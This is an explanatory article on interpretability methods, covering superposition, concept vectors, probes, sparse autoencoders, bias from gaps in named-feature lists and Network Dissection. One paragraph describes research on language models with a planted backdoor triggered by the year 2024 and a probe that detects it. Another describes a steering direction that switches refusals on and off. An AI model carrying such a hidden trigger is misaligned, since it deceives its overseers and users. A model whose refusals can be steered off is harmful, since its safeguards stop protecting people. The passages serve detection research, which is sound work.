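# Describing neural network activations with named features from prior knowledge

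## Activations, named features and where the names come from

A neural network turns an input (a photograph, a sentence, a chess position) into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation. It can contain thousands of numbers, and a reader can't tell what they stand for just by looking at them.

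Interpretability researchers sometimes describe a network's activations using a vocabulary from outside the network. They fix a list of properties that already have human names, such as "striped", "afraid" or "DNA repair", and measure how strongly each of these named features is present in an activation. This produces a table of words and scores. How useful the table is depends on how the network stores such properties and on whether the list includes the right words.

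### One unit, several meanings

An activation is a vector $h(x)$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $x$ is the input and $d$ is the number of units, or neurons, in the layer. Some units stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of units in the early layers of an image classifier that respond to curves, but says that such units seem to be rare in large language models. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection.

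The architecture explains part of this. In the main channel of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, no operation acts on each coordinate separately. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates but not the model's behaviour, so a single coordinate there has no particular reason to mean anything. But units also mix meanings in layers where a non-linear function acts on each one separately. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

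Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were constantly active, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. But features whose directions aren't exactly at right angles interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

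A colour example in Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, shows why it matters that features are rarely active together. Let red be the direction $(1,0)$, green $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A dark red (one third of full red) and a salmon (full red plus two thirds each of green and blue) both land on the point $(\tfrac13,0)$, so they have the same activation. If at most two of the three primaries ever occur together, which rules out salmon, each point corresponds to exactly one colour. For $d$ units and $n$ features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that one can recover which features are active, with high probability, when up to roughly $d/\log n$ of them are active at random. If the guarantee must cover every possible combination, the limit is nearer $\sqrt d$.

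This evidence doesn't prove that large language models use superposition, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis. Units can mix meanings even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own, and the tools for separating those meanings can return interpretable features even where there was no superposition.

### Features as directions

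The toy network and the colour example both treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation that extends further along that direction has more of the feature. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list language-model features for which experiments support it, such as the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. They also list counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles, and numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. These counterexamples refute the claim that all features are directions. The weaker claim that some features are directions is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that features are directions is definite only once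 it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature.

How well a linear model can read a feature from activations can depend on the vocabulary used to describe that feature. Lee and colleagues recount that in 2023, Nanda and colleagues tried to read the board from the activations of a small language model trained on records of the game Othello. Linear models got 99% right when trained to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces, but only 62 to 75% when trained to tell white pieces from black ones. The lower scores had looked like evidence against a linear representation, but the network did represent the board linearly, by "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour.

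### Where the names come from

A knowledge set is the list of named features that researchers fix in advance, together with the material that defines each one. That material usually comes from one of four sources.

Labelled examples are the most flexible source of names. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) defined "striped" with a set of photographs of striped things, and found that about 30 pictures from a search engine could be enough to define a concept. Anything else the pictures have in common also becomes part of the named feature. When Kim and colleagues sorted images of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

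When the names come from a word list, the words themselves define the features. *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization* (2022) runs the text of each concept through the same network that processes the inputs and uses the resulting vector to represent the concept. Curated databases, such as catalogues of which genes take part in which biological process, supply names and members in bulk, but they also reflect the habits of the people who compiled them. In some domains, experts can write a function that computes the feature. For example, a short program that replays the moves of an Othello game can label every square of the board without human judgement about individual examples.

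All four are incomplete. Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a map from the network's vector space to a space of human concepts, and say that the map cannot cover every human concept. The lack of names for some of what the network represents may matter more. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which need not have any natural human description. A coverage gap occurs when the network represents something that the knowledge set has no name for. The set also has study bias if it has more names and fuller entries for whatever people have studied most. Both distort the scores, in ways that can be traced with simple arithmetic.

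*Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation* (2019) is an early, small-scale example with most parts of this approach. Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke wanted to explain word2vec, a system that represents each English word as a vector. They took their concepts from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a database that links words to categories ("chair" to "furniture") and holds about 5.4 million concepts. They kept only the 637 concepts with at least 100 sufficiently typical members, and trained a small network to take a word's vector and return a score for each concept.

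For "listening", a word absent from the training data, the high-scoring concepts included "sound" and "stimulus". A plain similarity comparison also ranked "personality" and "filling" highly. Overall accuracy was poor, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.22. F1 varied widely between concepts, from 0.81 for "province" and 0.76 for "choreographer" to zero for "location", "dish", "meal" and "salad". Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that concepts with sharp boundaries are easier, but say they cannot explain the zeros for the food concepts. The profile for "Jealousy" contains "emotion" and "feeling", as expected, but also "band", "song" and "novel". The capital letter may have made the word look like a title, or the database may contain many entertainment entries, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

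### Three ways of using a knowledge set

Schwarzenberg and colleagues took a trained network and scored it against a list of names they already had. Kim and colleagues took the same approach in their work with striped photographs. This approach is the most direct and doesn't require retraining the network, but it can only return names from the list.

In the second approach, an algorithm first finds recurring features in the activations without using labels, and researchers then look for a name that fits each one. In biology, they often do this with an enrichment test, which checks whether a feature's top items overlap a named set more than expected by chance. Suppose a feature responds most strongly to 100 proteins out of 20,000, and a database assigns 200 of the 20,000 to DNA repair. By chance, the 100 would include one DNA-repair protein on average. If they include 20, "DNA repair" is a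 plausible name. A feature that matches no named set is kept without a name, whereas direct scoring would never have found it.

In the third approach, researchers choose the names before training. A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit must predict one named feature, and the rest of the network receives only those predictions, so the explanation is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy falls when the list of features omits something the task needs. Later designs widen the layer to carry extra information. This restores accuracy but also allows leakage, in which a named feature's score carries information that isn't part of the name's meaning.

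### The scores

To score a named feature $c$ in a trained network one needs a concept vector $v_c$, the direction that stands for it. The simplest recipe is a difference of means. Average the activations of inputs that have the feature, average those of inputs that lack it, and subtract:

$$v_c = \mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid \text{not } c].$$

The alternative is to train a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the label from the activation:

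$$\hat y = g(w^\top h(x) + b).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the learned parameters and, for a yes-or-no feature, $g$ converts the result into a probability. The weight vector $w$ serves as the concept vector, which is how Kim and colleagues obtained theirs. The two methods can give different vectors, because a difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, while a probe gives the most weight to whatever separates them best.

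Either method returns a vector for any input, even two random sets of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each concept vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random counterexamples, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the output was consistent. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same probe on randomly assigned labels to see how much worse it does. If the gap is small, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

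With a vector in hand, the projection score says how strongly an activation points along it:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{v_c^\top\,(h(x)-\mu)}{\lVert v_c\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over some reference set of inputs. Some authors leave out $\mu$, and some also divide by the length of the activation, which gives the cosine similarity.

Projection handles each name as if the others did not exist. That is harmless if the concept vectors are at right angles, but related concepts rarely are. Kim and colleagues mention brown hair and black hair, whose vectors overlap heavily, so an activation that points along one also scores on the other. Joint regression fits all the concept vectors at once:

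$$h(x) = \mu + \sum_c \alpha_c(x)\, v_c + r(x),$$

with the coefficients $\alpha_c$ chosen to make the remainder $r(x)$ as short as possible. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix $V$, and none is a combination of the others, the solution is

$$\alpha = (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top (h-\mu).$$

The matrix $V^\top V$ holds the overlaps between the names, and its inverse adjusts the projection scores so that overlapping names do not count the same part of the activation twice. For unit-length vectors at right angles, the matrix is the identity and the coefficients equal the projection scores. The residual $r(x)$ is the part of the activation that the named features do not account for. When there are more names than dimensions, the formula fails for the same reason that dark red and salmon coincided, and choosing the coefficients requires a further rule, such as preferring few non-zero coefficients.

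A sparse autoencoder starts from the same additive picture but learns the directions itself, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which few entries differ from zero, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by $z$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $D$ is the decoder. The first term rewards a faithful copy and the second rewards a short list, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. People, or another language model, then look at the inputs on which an entry is largest and propose a name. The dictionary is less solid than this may sound. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features survive a change of random seed, and that a feature for "starts with S" may stay silent on "short" because a feature for that one word has taken over. For a property that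 is already on the list, a simple probe may serve as well: *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing. Their real use is in finding what nobody thought to list.

### Readable and used

A high score shows that a feature can be read from an activation, but not that the network uses the feature, since a layer may carry information that no later computation uses. To find out, one has to intervene by changing the feature in the activation and observing how the network's output changes.

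Ablation removes a feature from the activation and lets the network carry on from there. For a single direction $v$ the edit is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,$$

which leaves nothing along $v$. If the behaviour changes, something along that direction mattered. If it stays the same, the feature may still be in use, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. An imprecise ablation can also damage neighbouring features, and then a change in behaviour proves less than it seems to.

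Steering instead adds a multiple of the vector, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, to test whether the behaviour changes as expected. In a well-known example from 2024, researchers took the mean activation on prompts that a language model refuses and subtracted the mean on matched prompts that it answers. They could turn refusals on by adding the resulting direction and off by removing it. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but warn against treating it as an explanation, because the added vector may affect several features at once and a direction that works on one task can fail on another.

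*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that align with a truthfulness probe also affect a model's answers. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from 2024, was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The paper ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-16 lists shared two features. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The difference between the first two groups is partly due to selection, since the first group was chosen in part for its effect on the answers, and on held-out statements it shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Still,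 the features most aligned with the probe had surprisingly little effect on the answers.

How easily a probe can read a feature from an activation can differ from how much that activation affects the network's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the activation that belong to the objects between images flipped the prediction, although probes could recover little of the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction.

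For some purposes, such as detection, reading activations is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models with a planted backdoor, which behaved normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. The detector was the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector's success may therefore not have depended on its direction meaning "dangerous".

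## How gaps and uneven coverage distort the scores

A coverage gap or study bias in the knowledge set can cause large errors in the scores, even if features are directions, the activations contain no noise and every concept vector is exact.

### A missing name

Let $A$ and $B$ be unit-length concept vectors with a cosine of 0.6, so that they overlap as two related concepts might. For some input, the network computes $h = 1A + 2B$, measured from the average activation so that $\mu$ drops out. The knowledge set contains $A$ but has no name for $B$. The projection score for $A$ is

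$$A^\top h = 1 + 2(0.6) = 2.2,$$

more than twice the true value of 1. If the input had no $A$ at all, and $h$ were just $2B$, the score would still be 1.2. That is higher than the score of an input with $A$ at strength 1 and no $B$, so a ranking by this score would put an input without the feature above one that has it. The extra 1.2 is leakage in its simplest form.

The fit can look good even when a feature is missing. The squared length of $h$ is $1 + 4 + 2(1)(2)(0.6) = 7.4$, and the component along $A$ accounts for $2.2^2 = 4.84$ of it, or 65%. That looks reasonable for a single name, although more than half of the score comes from $B$. If the cosine were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the score would rise to 2.9 and the share explained to 96%. The fit looks better and the error grows as the missing feature gets closer to the named one.

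Joint regression repairs the scores once $B$ has a name. The two projection scores are 2.2 for $A$ and 2.6 for $B$, and correcting each for the overlap gives

$$\alpha_A = \frac{2.2 - 0.6(2.6)}{1 - 0.6^2} = 1, \qquad \alpha_B = \frac{2.6 - 0.6(2.2)}{1 - 0.6^2} = 2.$$

The same reasoning works for any number of names. Put the named concept vectors in the columns of $V$ and the missing ones in the columns of $U$, and suppose the activation is $h = V\alpha + U\beta$, plus a remainder at right angles to the named vectors. A regression on the named vectors alone returns

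$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha + (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top U\,\beta.$$

The second term is the error. The matrix in front of $\beta$ holds the coefficients from regressing each missing vector on the named ones, and $\beta$ holds the strengths of the missing features. In the example these are 0.6 and 2, so the error is 1.2. Econometricians call this error omitted-variable bias, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as the same product of two coefficients. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces this result to a 1938 paper by Cochran, with a special case in Fisher in 1925.

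*Long Story Short* (2021), a paper on omitted variables in causal machine learning, points out that the more of the outcome the observed variables explain, the less bias omitted variables can cause. In the two-vector example, this holds for a fixed overlap, where the error is 0.75 times the residual's length of 1.6. But the multiplier grows with the overlap, and at a cosine of 0.95 it is about 3. A small residual is therefore reassuring only if one can rule out a missing feature very close to a named one.

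Scores can be wrong even when the residual is zero. Suppose the true description is $h = A + 2B$, where $B = 0.6A + 0.8C$ and $C$ is another named feature at right angles to $A$. With $B$ still missing from the list, a regression on $A$ and $C$ gives $h = 2.2A + 1.6C$ exactly. The score for $A$ is too high, and $C$ gets 1.6 although it was never present. Adding $B$ to the list isn't enough to correct the scores, because three vectors in a plane allow infinitely many exact solutions. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients would recover $A + 2B$, whose sum is 3 rather than 3.8, but only because the true description happens to have the smallest sum in this example.

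A missing feature unrelated to anything on the list distorts the scores much less. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so a missing feature of strength 2 would shift a score by about 0.06, though it would still leave a large residual. The size of the residual is therefore an unreliable guide to the scores' accuracy, since scores can also be badly wrong when almost all of the activation is explained.

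When a feature is missing from the named list, scoring more inputs only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. More examples may not improve a concept vector either. Suppose $B$ is active, at strength 1, in 70% of the pictures that have $A$ and 20% of those that lack it. If $A$ is also at strength 1 when present, the difference between the two groups' means is $A + 0.5B$, and this vector picks up $B$ even if the two directions are at right angles. *Linear Model and Extensions* derives the corresponding result for comparisons between a treated and an untreated group, where the bias depends on how much the mean of the omitted variable differs between them. Adding pictures from the same source leaves the difference in $B$ at 0.5. Choosing pictures so that $B$ is equally common in both groups removes the difference, but this requires already suspecting $B$.

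### More names, more matches

Uneven coverage causes a different error when an algorithm has found a feature without labels and researchers then look for a name that fits. Some names will fit by luck. If each label matches an unrelated feature 1% of the time, and the matches are independent, a field with $m$ labels produces at least one match with probability

$$1 - 0.99^m.$$

If each label has a 1% chance of matching an unrelated feature by luck, the chance of at least one match is 63% for a field with 100 labels and 5% for a field with 5. Of 1,000 features unrelated to either field, about 634 would get a name from the larger field and 49 from the smaller. Anyone who counted the names would conclude that the network mainly represents the larger field. Labels in real lists overlap, so their lucky matches tend to fall on the same features, which lowers the 63% somewhat. Always taking the best-scoring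 name instead of setting a threshold is worse, because if all 105 labels are equally irrelevant, the best-scoring one comes from the larger field 95% of the time.

Requiring a match to recur on an independent set of inputs can fix this. The false-match rate per label falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of a false name falls to 1% for the larger field and 0.05% for the smaller. This works for photographs and sentences, because more can always be collected. A genome has a fixed number of genes, so a chance overlap between a feature's top genes and a named set may recur. The usual defence there is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of labels, which holds both fields to about 1%. But a label in the larger field must then pass a threshold 20 times stricter than one in the smaller field, so a weak but real match is easier to miss there.

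Neither remedy adds the missing names. If the network represents 20 distinct features from each field, at most 5 of them can be named correctly in the field with 5 labels, whatever the threshold.

Biology offers good measurements of how uneven a real knowledge set is. The Gene Ontology is the most widely used catalogue of what genes do, and each entry, or annotation, links a gene to a term such as "cell cycle". In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) found that 16% of protein-coding human genes in the 2015 version had more than ten annotations each and together held 58% of the total, while about a third had none. These figures exclude annotations that software assigned without a curator's judgement, but including them doesn't remove the imbalance. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic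 Era*, a later survey, found one gene, *transforming growth factor beta 1*, under more than 1,000 terms, another under 2, and 611 protein-coding genes under none. A feature whose top 20 genes include *transforming growth factor beta 1* therefore overlaps more than 1,000 named sets because of that gene alone.

The imbalance in gene annotation has lasted. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every gene has the same number of annotations and near 1 when a few genes have almost all of them. Among human genes with at least one annotation, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, counted only annotations backed by experiments and found values between 0.4 and 0.65 throughout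 2013–2022, depending on the measure and the branch of the catalogue. The one improvement was among proteins that already had annotations by 2013, for which inequality in the information about molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

More research doesn't automatically make gene annotation more even. Haynes and colleagues suggest this is because biologists run an enrichment test on a list of genes, use the terms it returns to pick genes for follow-up, and publish the results. The database then gains more annotations for genes that already had many, while genes without annotations drop out at the start. When Haynes and colleagues simulated several ways the database might have grown, the closest match to its history was growth increasingly biased towards genes that began with many annotations.

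Poorly studied genes are also more likely to be specific to primates, as Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020) found in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* adds that they tend to be evolutionarily younger and active at lower levels and in fewer tissues. A network feature that picked out young, tissue-specific genes would therefore be harder to name than one that picked out old genes active everywhere, even if the network represented both groups equally well.

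### Half-filled entries

A name can be on the list and still fail to match because its entry is incomplete. The enrichment test makes it possible to calculate the loss. Take 2,000 genes, a feature and its top 20 genes, and a named set with 50 true members, 6 of which are among the 20. By chance one would expect $20 \times 50/2{,}000 = 0.5$. The p-value is the probability that 20 genes drawn at random, without putting any back, would include at least 6 members. With $N$ genes, a set of size $K$, a top list of size $n$ and an overlap of $k$, it is

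$$p = \sum_{j \ge k} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Each term is the number of ways to draw exactly $j$ members and $n-j$ other genes, divided by the number of ways to draw any $n$ genes. Here the sum is 0.0000053. If the database holds 1,000 named sets, the Bonferroni threshold is $0.05/1{,}000 = 0.00005$, and the set passes.

Now suppose the database records only 25 of the 50 members, and 3 of the 6 in the top list. The feature and the biology are unchanged, but the p-value is now 0.0017, about 320 times larger, and the set fails. Among 1,000 sets tested, we would expect one or two to score this well by chance. A less strict correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted names that are false. At a limit of 5%, it would accept this set only if it accepted at least 34 others too.

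After half the memberships are lost, the overlap averages three, though it could be higher by chance. An overlap of four would still not be enough, because with a recorded set of 25 it gives a p-value of 0.00008, which is above the test's threshold. The test needs an overlap of at least five. If the 25 missing members are a random half of the full set, there is a 9.5% chance that at least five of the original six are still recorded. The test would therefore miss a match about nine times in ten that it would have found with the complete entry.

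A longer gene list can make up for missing records. If the feature's top 40 genes include 12 true members, 6 of them on record, the p-value returns to about 6 in a million. This works only if the feature picks out members as reliably at ranks 21 to 40 as in the top 20 and the database entry lists some of them.

In a real example from influenza research, Tomczak and colleagues tested 967 genes whose activity changes in influenza against successive versions of the Gene Ontology. Biologists have known since 1981 that an infected host produces interferon-gamma, a signalling protein that switches on many defensive genes. The Gene Ontology added the term "response to interferon-gamma" in 2008, but until 2011 the term was assigned to only 15 genes, 2 of them among the 967. It first became significant in 2012, when it grew to 87 genes. Tomczak and colleagues think the growth followed the surge of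 influenza research after the 2009 pandemic. The same 967 genes gave 4 significant terms with the 2004 version, none of them related to immunity, and 112 with the 2015 version.

Annotation projects have deliberately produced similar effects. *The Gene Ontology of eukaryotic cilia and flagella* reports that the p-value for one standard list of genes for cilia, the hair-like structures on cells, fell from $6.1\times10^{-72}$ in 2012 to $1.5\times10^{-214}$ in 2017. The 2012 result was already overwhelmingly significant, so the change made no practical difference. *Representing Kidney Development Using the Gene Ontology* gives a more telling example, because most of the terms that were significant after its annotation work had not been significant before.

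Researchers disagree about how unstable enrichment results are. Tomczak and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies that found them fairly stable, including one by Groß and colleagues. That study covered two datasets, included only terms with at least 20 genes and gave credit for terms with similar meanings. Tomczak and colleagues counted only identical terms as matches, which exaggerates the change when a near-synonym replaces an old term. But this effect is too small to explain a jump from 4 terms to 112.

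### Strong and weak signals

A complete list with complete entries would remove all these errors, but the scores could still be misleading because networks don't represent all features equally strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks reported both features perfectly on new data.

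Lampinen and colleagues then used each feature's value to predict the activations in the last layer before the output, and measured how much of the variance it explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the finding with an example in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Variance grows with the square of a signal's strength, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the easy signal is about 3.2 times as strong. Ranking features by score would put the hard one far down, although the network's task depended on both equally. Leaving a strong feature out of the named set also distorts the other scores more. If the easy feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.2 with the hard feature's, leaving out the easy feature would add about 0.6 to the hard feature's score, which should be 1.

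Steering confirmed that the weak signal mattered. Adding or subtracting the hard feature's vector flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the easy feature. This took a smaller change to the activations than flipping the answers about the easy feature did.

Part of the difference comes from the order of learning, since networks usually learn simple features first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference, but to eliminate it, Lampinen and colleagues also had to count every pattern of the four inputs as a separate label. A network can use several methods to compute whether a sum is odd, and each leaves different intermediate results in the activations, which a list containing only the final answer omits. Rarity also matters, because features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult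 features present in half of it.

These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, which let the experimenters be sure that both features played the same role. The pattern also appeared in small transformers, but it has exceptions. Residual networks, a common type of image network in which layers add their results to their input, represented shape more strongly than colour on one task, even though they learned colour first. A fixed correction for simplicity would therefore not suit every network.

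More data doesn't help either, since further inputs only measure the 5% more precisely. Rescaling every signal to the same strength would amplify noise, because all but two dimensions of the two-feature network's last layer have no effect on the answers. A sparse autoencoder may have the same problem, since its training rewards copying strong signals first, though Lampinen and colleagues raise this as a concern and didn't test it. Ablation and steering can show that a weak feature matters, but only after someone has found it. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from the behaviour instead, by cataloguing what a system can do and checking whether the known features account for all of it. In the two-feature network, that check would show that the easy feature has no influence on half of the answers.

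## Network Dissection: naming the units of image networks with labelled pictures

Network Dissection names the units of an image network by comparing the parts of a picture where a unit is active with the parts that people have labelled. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017), and later researchers have extended it and used it as a baseline. Like the work on striped photographs, it scores a trained network against a fixed list of named features. However, it uses the network's own units as its only directions instead of computing a new direction for each feature. It gives each unit the name that fits best, if any fits well enough.

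### Marked pictures and the overlap score

The networks are convolutional, so each unit applies the same filter at every position in the picture. A unit's activation is therefore a map rather than a single number, and a unit for lamps should be active where the lamps are.

The knowledge set is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Bau and colleagues built it by merging several collections of pictures in which people had outlined and labelled regions. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture, and software assigned the colour names.

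| Category | Labels | Average pictures per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

There are 1,197 labels in total, fewer than the sum of the category counts, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. On average, an object label has 13 times as many pictures as a scene label.

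To score a unit $k$, the method first sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the picture $x$ and marks the region $M_k(x)$ where the activation is above the threshold. If $L_c(x)$ is the region with label $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

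This score is the intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels, the unit is active on 5,000 of them and lamps cover 10,000. An overlap of 577 pixels is enough for a score of 0.04, so the unit can get the name "lamp" even if 88% of its active region lies elsewhere. Chance would give an overlap of only about 50 pixels.

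The fixed 0.5% also limits which labels a unit can get. If a colour covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that is active only on that colour scores at most $0.5/20 = 0.025$ and gets no name. No unit can be named after a colour that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels, however well the unit detects it. The limits are less exact for the other categories, because the method scores each category only on pictures that have at least one label from it. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed how many units got names but not how the networks ranked.

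### Which units got names

Bau and colleagues first tested whether nameable features align with single units more than with random directions in activation space. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. The number of distinct labels that matched a unit fell by 80%, although the rotated activations contain the same information. In the longer paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the layers above and got almost the same accuracy with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%). Training had therefore aligned some nameable features with single units in this layer, though the network could have done its task about as well without that alignment.

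To test the names, Bau and colleagues showed people the regions that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The first column below gives the number of units for which people accepted a description written by another person. The other columns give, for those units only, the share for which raters accepted the human description and the share for which they accepted Network Dissection's name.

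| Layer | Units people could describe | Human description accepted | Network Dissection name accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The names were worst in the first layer, where most units respond to colours and textures. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colour and texture labels match only a minority of the units there well. In the fifth layer, where units for objects dominate, the names came closer to the human descriptions. Even so, raters rejected the name for 29% of units that another person could describe.

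To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted the distinct labels that matched at least one unit in the last convolutional layer. ResNet, the deepest network they tested, had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures never receives colour as an input, and it had almost no units for colours. This suggests that the counts reflect real differences between networks.

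Networks trained on Places, a collection of scenes, matched more labels than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of object pictures. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it. Broden's choice of labels may also contribute. Of the 365 scene classes in one version of Places, 267 are also Broden labels, but Broden lacks ImageNet's class names, many of which are breeds of dog. If ten units each detected a different breed and all matched "dog", they would add only one label to the count.

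Most units in ResNet got no name. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of the units scored above 0.04 for any label, and that only about a quarter of the labels matched a unit. The count leaves out the unnamed units, some of which may mix several meanings, while others may detect something that Broden has no label for. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a human concept missing from Broden won't score well.

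### Combining labels

Combining existing labels can extend the list without marking more pictures. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They ran the search on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet trained on Places. At each step, the search tries adding each label to each of the ten best formulas so far, then keeps the best ten.

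The average overlap score of a unit's best match rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. Its ten-part formula, which scored 0.17, includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to detect sports grounds in general. The formulas also separated units that had shared a name. "Pool table" was the best single label for 15 units, and only 42% of the single labels in use belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of the three-part formulas.

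Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 units. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas with a visual theme but no obvious verbal one. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search approximated one by combining labels for objects that have such rails. The formula is useful only if a person looks at the pictures and works out what the objects have in common.

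Part of the higher score comes from searching more candidates, since the best formula can never score lower than the best single label. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations, and notes that keeping only the best few formulas during the search doesn't guarantee the best result. A poor score may therefore mean that the search missed a better formula or that the label set lacks the right label.

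A formula's overlap with a unit doesn't show how the network uses the unit, which Mu and Andreas tested indirectly by editing pictures. A unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a picture blue, ResNet-18 and several other networks switched to "grotto". Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though the other networks didn't make this mistake. The formulas had helped predict these errors, but the edits changed the whole input rather than the unit alone, so ablating the unit would be a more direct test.

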